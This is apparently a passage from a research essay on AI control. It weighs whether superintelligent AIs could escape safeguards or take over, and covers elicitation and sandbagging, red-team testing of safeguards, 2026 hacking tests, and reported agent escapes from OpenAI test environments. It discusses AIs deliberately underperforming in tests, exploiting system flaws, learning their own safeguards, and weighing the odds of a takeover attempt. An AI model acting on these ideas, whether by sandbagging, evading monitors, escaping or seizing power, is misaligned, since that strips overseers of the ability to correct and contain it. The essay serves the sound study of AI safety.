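Byrnes agrees with Luuk that a superintelligence would not begin by knowing everything. Its ability to find things out would make it superintelligent. He compares it to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Even if they knew nothing about cryptocurrency, they could understand it better than any human expert after a day of reading and experimenting with the code. This seems plausible, but cryptocurrency is a favourable example because someone can learn about it entirely from documents and software.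 Byrnes and Luuk disagree mainly about how much an AI would need to know that isn't already available in documents or software.

### Could an AI get the access it lacks?

Restricting access works only if the AI can't talk, buy or break its way past the restriction. To stop a manipulator, Luuk relies on checkpoints such as rules that several people must approve a critical action and verify the request through separate channels. An organisation that follows such rules strictly would be much harder to manipulate than a single employee.

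He also admits that companies have commercial reasons to give AIs broad permissions and remove approvals that cause delays. Approvals are a weak defence against superhuman strategies anyway, since people may authorise every step of a plan they can't recognise as harmful.

Byrnes argues more generally that intelligence creates access. He uses the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as profitable trades, badly protected computers and people who are easy to manipulate. A superintelligence might find a great deal of it where a person would find none. If so, Luuk's C depends partly on I, and a developer can't measure an AI's access by listing its official permissions.

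Luuk considers the extreme form of this idea, which he calls the universal exploitability premise. The premise is that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to critical authority, and that a superintelligence will find it. He concedes that if this is true, control is ultimately futile and alignment is the only safeguard. This is a major concession, because the premise is close to the claim that a galaxy-brained level of capability exists.

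He replies that superintelligence doesn't guarantee success. The AI has to find the flaw, obtain the information and permissions to exploit it, and act before people respond. Whether it can do so depends on the system it faces.

The premise is more plausible as a claim that flaws exist than as a claim about what an AI could do with them. Most large programs contain mistakes that their programmers missed, but an AI can't exploit a flaw it can't reach, just as a prisoner locked in a cell can't use a broken outer gate. Designers can also make the most important safeguards simple. A switch that cuts the power to a data centre leaves little room for hidden flaws, although the people who decide when to use it are much more complex. And defenders can search for flaws before they switch the AI on.

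On the other hand, the AI may need only one usable flaw, and the defenders can't be sure they have found them all. The flaws left in a system might be ones that only an AI much cleverer than people could use. The premise would then be false at first and become true as AIs improved.

### Could an AI manage without people?

An AI that escaped its developers would still depend on electricity, chips and machinery that people maintain. Some writers on AI safety forums argue that this dependence matters as much to a takeover as intelligence does. Unless an AI can quickly develop technology that replaces long supply chains, it would undermine itself by wrecking the economy it runs on, and small groups of escaped AIs can't achieve much outside large data centres. Its best chance of gaining power would be to subvert the company that runs it from within, which is where control researchers put their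 safeguards. On this view, control depends heavily on those supply chains remaining hard for an AI to replace.

The argument that physical constraints prevent a fast takeover seems to be fairly uncommon. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, attributes it to only two speakers, while it lists ten who argue that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

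Molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, might remove much of the need for supply chains. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with almost any goal would find it, or something still more capable, useful. People who stress logistics reply that even a superintelligence would probably need a year or more of real experiments to develop it. This is Luuk's argument about T3 applied to one technology, and it has the same weakness, because nobody knows how many experiments a superintelligence would need.

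In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AIs could survive and multiply if every person died. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that AIs will never be able to do it.

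Lee's doubts come mostly from watching simple robots spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he saw small delivery robots that worked well and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He thinks going from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. He also suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories might take decades, because much of what the workers know isn't written down.

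Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their "brains" than their bodies, so better AI could make existing machines far more useful. Companies have a strong financial reason to train AIs on skilled factory work, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn missing skills by trial and error. She also thinks that AIs might design small self-replicating machines based on biology, which would remove the need for a huge number of robots. Lee's examples are good evidence about how fast people have deployed robots, but weaker evidence about AIs that could do much of the engineering themselves. Those AIs would still have to build factories and replace worn-out parts.

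But an AI doesn't have to be self-sufficient to take over. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AIs would need to manage without people before they could kill everyone and survive, but that they might gain lasting power earlier by persuading or coercing people to do the physical work. The forum post *one does not simply replace the humans* stresses how slow it would be to replace human industry. It argues that an AI would probably do better to keep people around, whatever its goal, because they already build and maintain the infrastructure. Dependence on people therefore makes early extinction less likely, but it doesn't rule out an early takeover.

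Where an AI could run matters as much as what it could build. Byrnes expects brain-like superintelligence to need very little computing power, possibly no more than a single consumer graphics chip. If he is right, guarding large data centres would not contain it for long. A reply to his essay argues that early versions would need far more computing power, which would make them easier to find and restrict. This seems more likely, because early AI systems have usually needed more computing power than later ones of similar ability, but the protection would be temporary.

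Logistics may also protect people for less time than Lee's estimates suggest, because companies are trying to remove their dependence on human workers. Cotra expects chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AIs could do the work. An AI might therefore gain control of robots, mines and power stations by waiting for people to hand them over.

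## Could we tell that the threshold was near?

We probably couldn't tell with much precision. A test can show that an AI has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, and nobody has a test for the point at which control as a whole becomes hopeless. In August 2026, OpenAI could not say whether one of its models had crossed a far narrower threshold, which covered only hacking and had been written down by the company in advance.

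The threshold is hard to find partly because it depends on both what AIs can do and what their safeguards can stop. These change at the same time, and developers could misjudge either one.

### The capability–control gap

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki call the difference between the two the capability–control gap and write it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

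C_AI stands for the ability of AI systems at time t to do things that have serious consequences. C_control stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt AIs. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens.

Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that it gives no universal safety threshold and no probability of catastrophe. A widening gap doesn't show that control has become inadequate, because the safeguards may still have a comfortable margin, and a steady gap may already be unsafe.

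Even the direction of change can depend on how people compare capability and control. Suppose capability rises from 100 to 200 on some index while control rises from 80 to 170. The gap has grown from 20 to 30, which suggests control is falling behind, but control has also risen from 80% to 85% of capability, which suggests it is catching up. The formula doesn't determine which comparison matters.

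Sienicki and Sienicki would rather assess which actions an AI may take in a particular arrangement, what could follow from them, and whether people could intervene in time. This seems more useful than a single number for the whole world. It also allows for control failing early, since a fairly limited AI can be hard to control if a company deploys it widely or lets it make important decisions.

### What a failed test means

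A test can show that an AI is able to do a dangerous task, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. The testers may have missed the right way to bring the ability out, or the AI may have held back. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better instructions, tools or extra training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "full capability elicitation" among the aims that AI companies' policies share, meaning that the companies intend to test models in ways that don't underestimate them.

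Uneven abilities make underestimates more likely. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a company that tests the security risks of AI reports how often two OpenAI models met set goals in attacks on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol, the older model, did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, though one would expect scores to fall as the challenges get harder. Some of this may be chance. Still, someone who had seen only Astra's medium score would probably have guessed too low for the hard challenges. We also can't tell from the zeros on the elite challenges whether the next model will need a small improvement or a large one to solve any.

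Some critics of control think that current tests measure the wrong things. They suspect that language models are already superhuman in areas nobody has examined properly, such as inferring what a writer is like from a text, and that this could make the models very persuasive. Some defenders of control reply that a model probably doesn't yet understand most writers better than their colleagues do, and that colleagues are not superhumanly persuasive. That is a reasonable answer about the general level of the skill, but an AI would not have to be better than people at every kind of persuasion, because one method that worked in one dangerous situation might be enough.

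An AI could also fail on purpose. A scheming AI has a reason to look weak in any test that determines how closely people will guard it, and if it can tell tests from ordinary use, it can look weak only when that helps. Whether an AI knows it is being tested matters most in tests of behaviour, because good conduct is weak evidence if the AI knows it is being watched. In a test of ability, the testers can openly ask the AI to do as much harm as it can, so knowing about the test distorts the result only if the AI also decides to underperform.

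Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers can do a lot to counter deliberate failure. In *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, he argues that if an AI already understands a task and could do it, training needs to change the AI very little to get it to perform. Developers can train it on a few human demonstrations and then reward its better attempts. He mentions preliminary results suggesting that this takes something like 30 examples rather than 1,000. Developers also need only about 500 attempts to check whether the training worked, since that is enough to measure a success rate to within a few percentage points.

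Oliver Habryka doubts that this would work for long tasks when the AI's goals are opposed to the developer's. The method also depends on people being able to demonstrate the task, or at least recognise a good attempt. They can do this for programming and most known kinds of hacking, but not for superhuman strategy, the kind of ability that matters most near the threshold.

### Better at its own aims than at ours

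Habryka has a more basic objection, which he calls his most important, though he says he doesn't yet have good language for it. He thinks there may be a very large gap between the abilities developers can elicit from an AI and the competence it can bring to its "most natural objectives". His example is that language models are vastly superhuman at predicting the next word of a text, which makes up most of their training, and nobody has found a way to get that level of performance from them on anything else. If a model came to pursue its own aims with the same competence, tests on other tasks would give little idea of what it could do.

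Greenblatt replies that, for control, developers only have to match what the AI can get itself to do when it tries, which he calls self-elicitation. They don't have to find everything it could possibly do, because an ability that neither they nor the AI can use is no immediate threat. Today's models are not good at drawing out their own abilities, so the developers' task may be easier than it sounds. A harmful plan also has to work the first time and without looking suspicious, which rules out much of what an AI might manage with unlimited practice.

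This is a good answer for AIs that resemble current ones. It is weaker as a way of telling when the threshold is near, because an AI might suddenly get better at drawing out its own abilities. Greenblatt himself says that elicitation problems could be "pretty bad", especially for wildly superhuman abilities.

Habryka also expects the way developers build and run AIs to change a lot. For example, they might find a way to apply a billion times as much computing power to a single attempt at a task. Greenblatt agrees that this is a serious concern and that it is hard to be confident about control in advance. He thinks it would be especially bad if the best way to build a controllable AI would produce an uncontrollable one when somebody let it search for longer. In that case, a developer could cross the threshold without training a new model, and a test of the model at its usual settings would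 give no warning.

### How much could the defences miss?

Developers can test safeguards as well as abilities. A common method is to have a "red team" of people or AIs play a scheming AI and try to get past the safeguards. Critics object that the red team may overlook something, and they would want to be 99.9% sure it hasn't, rather than 70%.

Defenders of the method reply that the red team doesn't have to find every strategy, only a representative sample. If the safeguards are general, and nobody has designed them around the strategies in the sample, they should stop most of the others too. If the safeguards stop all of 100 randomly chosen strategies, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such strategies would succeed. To get that figure below one in a thousand, the safeguards would have to stop all of about 3,000 strategies.

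The AI's ignorance also helps its overseers. Suppose it has 20 strategies that look equally promising to it, and the safeguards would catch 19 of them. If it doesn't know which one would work, it has a 95% chance of exposing itself. The earlier point that an AI will choose the plan its overseers are least likely to recognise therefore holds only if the AI knows what they would recognise. An AI that learned a lot about its own safeguards could become harder to control without becoming more capable in other ways.

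All of these calculations assume that the sample includes strategies like the one the AI will use, but a red team can't sample plans that nobody could think of. One control researcher sees a 10–20% chance that early transformatively useful AIs will have an ability so unlike anything people would have come up with that the defences don't carry over to it. The researcher also thinks good warning signs would quite likely come first.

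The estimate is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, but it is striking because it comes from a supporter of control and concerns the AIs for which control should work best. The implied chance of catastrophe is lower than 10–20%, because the AI would also have to be scheming, and its unforeseen ability would have to be enough to overcome every other obstacle. The original estimate would presumably be higher for much more capable AIs, but there is no comparable estimate for them.

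Developers can cautiously assume that every model stronger than GPT-4 might be scheming, so they don't have to work out exactly when models become able to scheme. They can't as easily avoid measuring when safeguards stop working, because assuming that the safeguards have already failed would mean not using the AI.

### Would faster progress give a warning?

People might hope to tell from the pace of progress that the threshold is near, even if they can't measure the distance to it. AIs that help with AI research could accelerate progress, and an observer who noticed the acceleration early would at least know that time was short. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how soon an ideal observer could notice it.

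In their model, improvements arrive at random times. Each one multiplies capability by some factor, and if the feedback is strong enough, each also makes the next arrive sooner on average. Capability then becomes infinite after a finite time, which Li and colleagues call the explosion. The infinity is best understood as the point where the model stops making sense. The observer has to decide, after watching a number of improvements arrive, whether they are coming at a steady rate or an accelerating one. The number needed is approximately

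n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong. It is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration. The quantity ℓ is roughly the fraction by which each improvement raises the rate of new improvements.

The table applies the formula to Li and colleagues' illustrative values, with capability at first doubling about every 4.5 months. The last row is rough because the formula is most accurate when ℓ is small.

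| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in capability by then | Average time to detection | Average time to explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 16.7 months |
| 10% | 29 | 16-fold | 11 months | 17 months |
| 100% | 8 | 256-fold | 17 months | 19 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer notices the acceleration with more than half of the time left. If it comes in a few large leaps, the observer notices it only after nearly all the time has gone and capability has grown enormously.

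The real situation would be worse, because this observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting rate and the strength of the acceleration in advance. Actual observers see papers, product releases and company statistics. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running its coding agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that this ratio doesn't measure how much useful research the agents do. Counting results is unreliable too. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI in October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

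Li and colleagues also show that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks, even just before the explosion. With improvements of 10%, the standard deviation stays at about 14% of the expected time left, and with doublings it stays at about 37%. The absolute uncertainty does shrink, since 14% of a month is only about four days. Not knowing the strength of the feedback is a bigger problem. If it might be close to the minimum needed for an explosion, the average waiting time is infinite even when an explosion is certain to happen eventually, so an "expected date" would be of little use.

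They also model a race between oversight and capability in which a fixed share of effort goes to oversight. Whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends on the exponents in the growth equations and, except in one borderline case, not on the size of that share. This suggests that monitoring how much a company spends on safety would be a poor way to tell whether control was about to fail, although a larger share could still delay that failure.

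None of this shows where the threshold is. Li and colleagues say that their explosion time is not a capability threshold and their figures are not forecasts. Control could fail long before progress visibly accelerates, or progress could accelerate and then level off while control still works.

### What the hacking tests show

The clearest recent evidence about dangerous capability comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, including one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without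 human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra got into the network on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

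This is strong evidence of capability, and it shows how quickly a test can become useless for measuring further progress. Once a model succeeds every time, the test can't show how much harder a network it could break into. The result is especially relevant to control because hacking is the main digital exception to the argument that intelligence needs slow experiments.

The test is much weaker evidence about safeguards. The institute had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In Carlsmith's comparison of control to a prison, this tested the bars with no guards on duty. But the bars matter too, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had been reviewed, where the models still found routes that nobody had put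 there. This gives some support to the idea that every complex system has a flaw that a capable enough AI will find, though the evidence comes from only one network with no defenders.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement in protection against misuse by people, but it has almost no bearing on control, because refusals depend on the model's cooperation and control has to work without it.

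### A threshold with a definition

OpenAI's experience with its own limits shows how hard it is to tell which level a model has reached, even with written thresholds. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. For hacking, the Critical level includes being able to devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance.

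In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, safety experts suggested in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) that the company might already have crossed this line. Under the framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In early August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra and paused some work, Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). By 18 August, the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might qualify as Critical, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

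So for a time the company couldn't tell whether its model had crossed the threshold for one ability, even with a definition agreed beforehand and specialists able to test it. It took precautions during that time, as a cautious policy should ensure. The threshold for control has no such definition, and it depends on many abilities at once.

OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards at the "Critical" level, whereas the threshold for control is the level at which safeguards no longer work. A model could be far above the first threshold and still below the second. OpenAI is relying on Astra being below the second, whether or not it has reached the first.

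### What the escapes show

OpenAI strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack in 2026, but in September an agent again got out of a supposedly secure test environment, and the company paused training for a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The agent reached the internet and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

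OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The company's most advanced training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that tracks all the models running in the company's research and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system breaks down, which is a sensible design because an accident or an attack on the system should not leave them running unsupervised.

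The improvement from two and a half hours to 35 seconds is smaller than it looks, because the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to act, whereas the two and a half hours include any time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A faster stop is very useful, but only against harm that people or monitors recognise.

If the threshold is relative to a given set of safeguards, these agents were arguably past it for OpenAI's containment at the time, even though they were nowhere near galaxy-brained. But control was not hopeless, because OpenAI was able to stop them and rebuild its defences. The incidents suggest that a leading company's safeguards can fall short of what is possible, more than they suggest that AIs have come close to defeating the best safeguards anyone could build. The second escape is more worrying because it happened after the company had tried to fix the problem.

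Escapes could be a warning if they became more frequent or more serious as models improved, but a developer can count only the ones it detects. A year with no detected escapes might mean that the safeguards had improved or that the AIs had become better at avoiding detection. Developers could estimate how many they miss by staging escapes and seeing how many their monitors catch. If the monitors caught eight out of ten staged escapes, for example, two detected real ones would suggest that there had been two or three in total. This estimate would be too low if real escapes were harder to detect than staged ones, which they probably would be with a more capable AI.

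## Is control worth having if it fails at some level?

Control can be worth having even if it eventually fails, as long as people achieve something lasting while it works. Redwood Research and its critics agree that no safeguards will work against arbitrarily capable AIs. They disagree about how much of the danger comes from AIs that safeguards could control, and about whether those AIs would do safety research good enough to protect people from more capable AIs later. Studies from 2026 give some evidence on the second question. Their results are encouraging for research where people can measure success, and mostly discouraging where success is a matter of judgement.

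### Wentworth's case against control research

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth starts with a simplified picture in which only two kinds of AI matter. Early transformative AI is roughly as capable as people, and superintelligence is far more capable. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless some hard technical alignment problems are solved first. Nobody knows how to solve them, so the hope behind control is that early AIs will find solutions. If they don't, preventing their escape makes little difference.

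Wentworth thinks early AIs probably won't work out how to align a superintelligence, for reasons unrelated to scheming. In the story he considers most typical, a company asks them how to do it, and they produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't test the answer without building a superintelligence, and its safety team has only worked on much weaker systems, so it mistakes the slop for a solution and goes ahead.

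There are many versions of this story. The AI might flatter the safety team by finding clever arguments for ideas the team already liked. If the team asks the AI to criticise its own proposal, it might give a convincing defence with a fatal gap, because persuading a few particular researchers is easier than solving the problem. Somebody might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, without learning whether its solution works.

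Wentworth thinks adding more generations of AI doesn't help, because people would then have to get the first generation to make the second solve the problem for the third, and so on up to superintelligence. Nested oversight involves a similar chain, but in this one the research has to be correct at every step.

Wentworth often hears researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2–20%, apparently because they think early AIs are that likely to scheme successfully. He finds the range sensible for that danger, but thinks most of the risk comes from other sources.

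A commenter on the essay illustrated the two-stage picture with a hypothetical 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and 99% from later AI, which gives humanity a 0.9% chance of surviving both. The example also assumes that a billion dollars would double the odds of surviving whichever stage it was spent on. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows repeat the calculation with different risks.

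| Risk from early AI | Risk from later AI | Chance of surviving both | With the money spent on early AI | With the money spent on later AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 47% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 60% | 47% |

The money does the most good when spent on the more dangerous stage, which supports Wentworth if he is right about where the danger is. The commenter still concluded that both kinds of work deserve funding. Even in the first row, spending on early AI raises the chance of saving everyone by about 1 in 2,000, which would be cheap at a billion dollars.

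The calculation assumes that progress is equally easy at both stages and that the stages are independent. A defender of control could dispute either assumption. For example, if scheming early AIs would sabotage the research meant to align later ones, controlling the early AIs would reduce the risk at both stages.

### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of total safety research effort. He thinks it is robustly good to stop scheming early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale, and that the burden of proof falls on anyone who would ignore the problem. He has not published a detailed estimate of how much this would reduce the risk, partly because an estimate would require forecasting the development of powerful AI.

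He also takes control to cover more than Wentworth does, including getting useful research out of scheming AIs, although Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. He thinks control probably still reduces the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models. If he is right, the AIs under control could include some that are better at research than any person, which makes it more plausible that they would solve problems people can't.

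None of this deals with slop from AIs that aren't scheming. Shlegeris would like people to work on that too, but he treats it as a separate problem that needs somewhat different methods.

In the comments, Shlegeris suggested that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. Wentworth answered that early AIs are unlikely to scheme enough, or competently enough, for that to be the main problem. For example, reading an AI's written reasoning might still be enough to catch it. Shlegeris also proposed asking an AI the same difficult question twice, in different words, and checking that its answers and explanations agree. Wentworth objected that an AI trained to match expert opinion would repeat any mistake the experts share.

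About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither he nor Shlegeris had argued for his side of their main disagreement. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Both scheming and those other problems are plausible dangers, and the exchange gives little basis for deciding which is larger.

### What could people do with controlled AIs?

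Habryka had raised a related problem a year earlier, in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*. Getting useful work out of scheming AIs is not yet a way to survive, he said, since by default it only makes people richer until the safeguards fail. He suggested three uses that could change this:

- Controlled AIs could help people understand alignment well enough to make a plan for all later AIs.
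- They could carry out some specific task that lets people control much smarter AIs. These might not be "literal galaxy-brains", but they would be smart enough that people could fairly safely leave the rest of the problem to them.
- They could make it easier for people to agree to slow down or stop, for instance by providing frightening demonstrations of what AIs can do.

Greenblatt's list overlaps with this one. His most ambitious option is to align the early AIs so well that people could safely hand them power. A more modest option is to find ways to control or align the next, more powerful AIs. Developers could also use early AIs to achieve most of what people wanted from powerful AI, such as making huge amounts of money, and then work with governments to keep anyone from building stronger systems for a long time.

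Greenblatt acknowledges that all of these options leave some problems for later AIs to solve. But he points out that people may not need an alignment method that works at every level of capability, which might be very hard to find. This partly answers Wentworth, because early AIs would not have to align a superintelligence if they could produce slightly more capable successors that were at least as trustworthy as human researchers. Each generation would then have an easier task, though a mistake in any generation could still be fatal.

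Greenblatt also suggests that people can put off much of the work of moving beyond control, because they could do it better with AI help. Habryka said this was perhaps the part of the approach that frightened him most. He wanted "huge warning flags" around any plan to build very powerful AIs first and decide what to do with them afterwards. Greenblatt agreed that developers should have a plan and start on the intended tasks in advance. He would also prefer serious, immediate limits on AI development if they were politically viable.

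Habryka's other major worry is that companies will use controlled AIs mainly to build better AIs. Even safety researchers would be tempted to keep increasing capability, because more capable AIs would give them more help and more evidence about scheming. A commenter on Wentworth's essay made a similar point, that AI help could speed up capabilities research as much as safety research. Suppose alignment needs 12 more years of work and superintelligence is six years away. If controlled AIs make all research three times faster, alignment will take four years, but superintelligence will arrive in two. AI help is therefore enough only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, or if people agree to a pause.

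Greenblatt accepts that this could make control research harmful overall, but he doesn't think a company that already has such AIs should therefore leave them uncontrolled. Safeguards against escape do little to speed up AI development, so they are less of a concern than methods that make AIs more useful. Scheming AIs might also want capabilities research to get ahead of safety research. In that case they would do their worst work on safety, so making them work properly would help safety the most.

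They also discussed how scheming AIs might hide some of their abilities, argue against safety measures, or stir up conflict among the people working with them. Greenblatt suggested including manipulative messages in about 1% of employees' interactions with AIs and checking that the employees report them. He thought this would be fairly straightforward technically, but that it might be hard to get an institution to do it.

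Some critics worry instead that control might work too well. By preventing small accidents, it could remove the warnings that would make governments act. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 gives this worry some support, because it followed a real escape. Defenders of control reply that the most dangerous failures, such as sabotaged research, might never become visible outside the company, so there will be no warning unless someone inside catches them. The defenders' argument seems stronger, provided that companies tell others what they catch.

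### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls the period that control relies on the "sweet spot". AIs in the sweet spot are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to deal with the risks from AI, but have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the safeguards. They could help by doing alignment research, forecasting risks, strengthening computer security, or designing ways for countries to verify that others are keeping an agreement.

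A natural strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there for as long as possible, and have the AIs do as much of this work as they can. If people can pause AI development only briefly, the best time may be when they reach the sweet spot. For example, if AIs made safety research ten times faster, a six-month pause would allow as much research as five years without their help.

Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to pause. Earlier attempts at restraint might make later ones easier by giving people practice and building the necessary institutions. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards the brink and promises to brake at the last moment.

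There may not be a usable sweet spot. AIs might become able to take over before they can help very much. Progress might be so fast that the period is too short to use, or people might be unable to get the AIs to do the helpful work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no "buffer" between the first AI that is an expert scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings. It predicts that AI will improve continuously and unevenly while many companies and countries put it to use. On this view, people would already depend heavily on AIs by the time those AIs could do most of the safety research.

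Carlsmith calls the capability levels above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AIs in this zone could take over, so people rely on them to choose not to. Safeguards can still help by leaving the AIs fewer ways to take over, making each attempt less likely to succeed, or requiring more AIs to cooperate. An AI with a modest desire for power, or a strong aversion to some of the actions a takeover would require, might then decide not to try.

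Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continuing to behave at 30, and a failed attempt at 0. It does better by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 30%. Safeguards that cut this chance from 50% to 20% would deter it, even though an attempt could still succeed. They wouldn't deter an AI that valued continuing to behave at only 10.

Control can therefore still be useful after it stops guaranteeing safety, but its value then depends partly on the AI's goals, which is one reason to combine it with alignment. This kind of deterrence would not work on a galaxy-brained AI that wanted power, because safeguards would hardly affect its chance of success.

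Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, criticised its picture of a single capability scale with a safe range. Companies differ in what they can handle safely, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. One company might be in the sweet spot while a careless competitor with an equally capable AI is already in the spicy zone. Carlsmith replied that he knew about such complications and had left them out for simplicity. They make the sweet spot harder to use, since a careful company can't keep everyone else in it.

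### Would alignment work do more good?

Some safety researchers accept that people need to get useful work out of early AIs, but think progress on alignment would help more with this than progress on control. They ask which kind of research would let people use AIs safely up to a higher level of capability.

On a hypothetical intelligence scale, an AI might need 200 points to take over if nobody tries to control it, and 225 if its developers use basic safeguards. Any additional safeguard would have to work against AIs above 225 points, which are better at defeating safeguards than the AIs that the basic ones stopped, so each further improvement may help less. Alignment researchers, by contrast, mostly struggle with training methods and data, which don't get better at defeating their techniques as AIs improve. A good alignment technique might therefore keep working for longer.

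This seems a good argument for expecting alignment to scale further, but control has other advantages. Developers can test safeguards on the AI they plan to use, in the setting where they will use it. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their AIs behave well, so outside researchers may add less by working on alignment. And control can help with AIs that are only partly aligned. If an AI cheats on 10% of difficult tasks, monitoring might reduce the rate to 2%. It could also stop AIs from sabotaging research, which they might do long before they were able to take over.

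The practical disagreement is smaller than the arguments suggest. One advocate of alignment work estimates that 5–6% of technical safety researchers work on control and 20–25% on alignment, and would like the ratio of alignment to control researchers to be about eight to one. A researcher more favourable to control suggests three or four to one, which is close to the current ratio. Neither would abandon control. If the estimate is roughly right, control gets much less than the 20% share that Shlegeris was defending.

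### Can people trust safety research done by AIs?

If AIs can do reliable safety research, a limited period of control could be very valuable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether they can in August 2026, on ten faults of language models including deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and inventing facts.

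For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce it in a small model. For up to 48 hours, they read earlier research, proposed and tested methods, and shared the results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The study scored the methods on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and kept one hidden from the AIs to see whether the improvements carried over.

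The AIs succeeded with all ten faults. Their best methods also improved the scores on the hidden benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea for each one. On deception, the AIs closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

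The comparison favored the AIs, because they could learn from their failures and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people had no chance to revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret it as evidence that AIs can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

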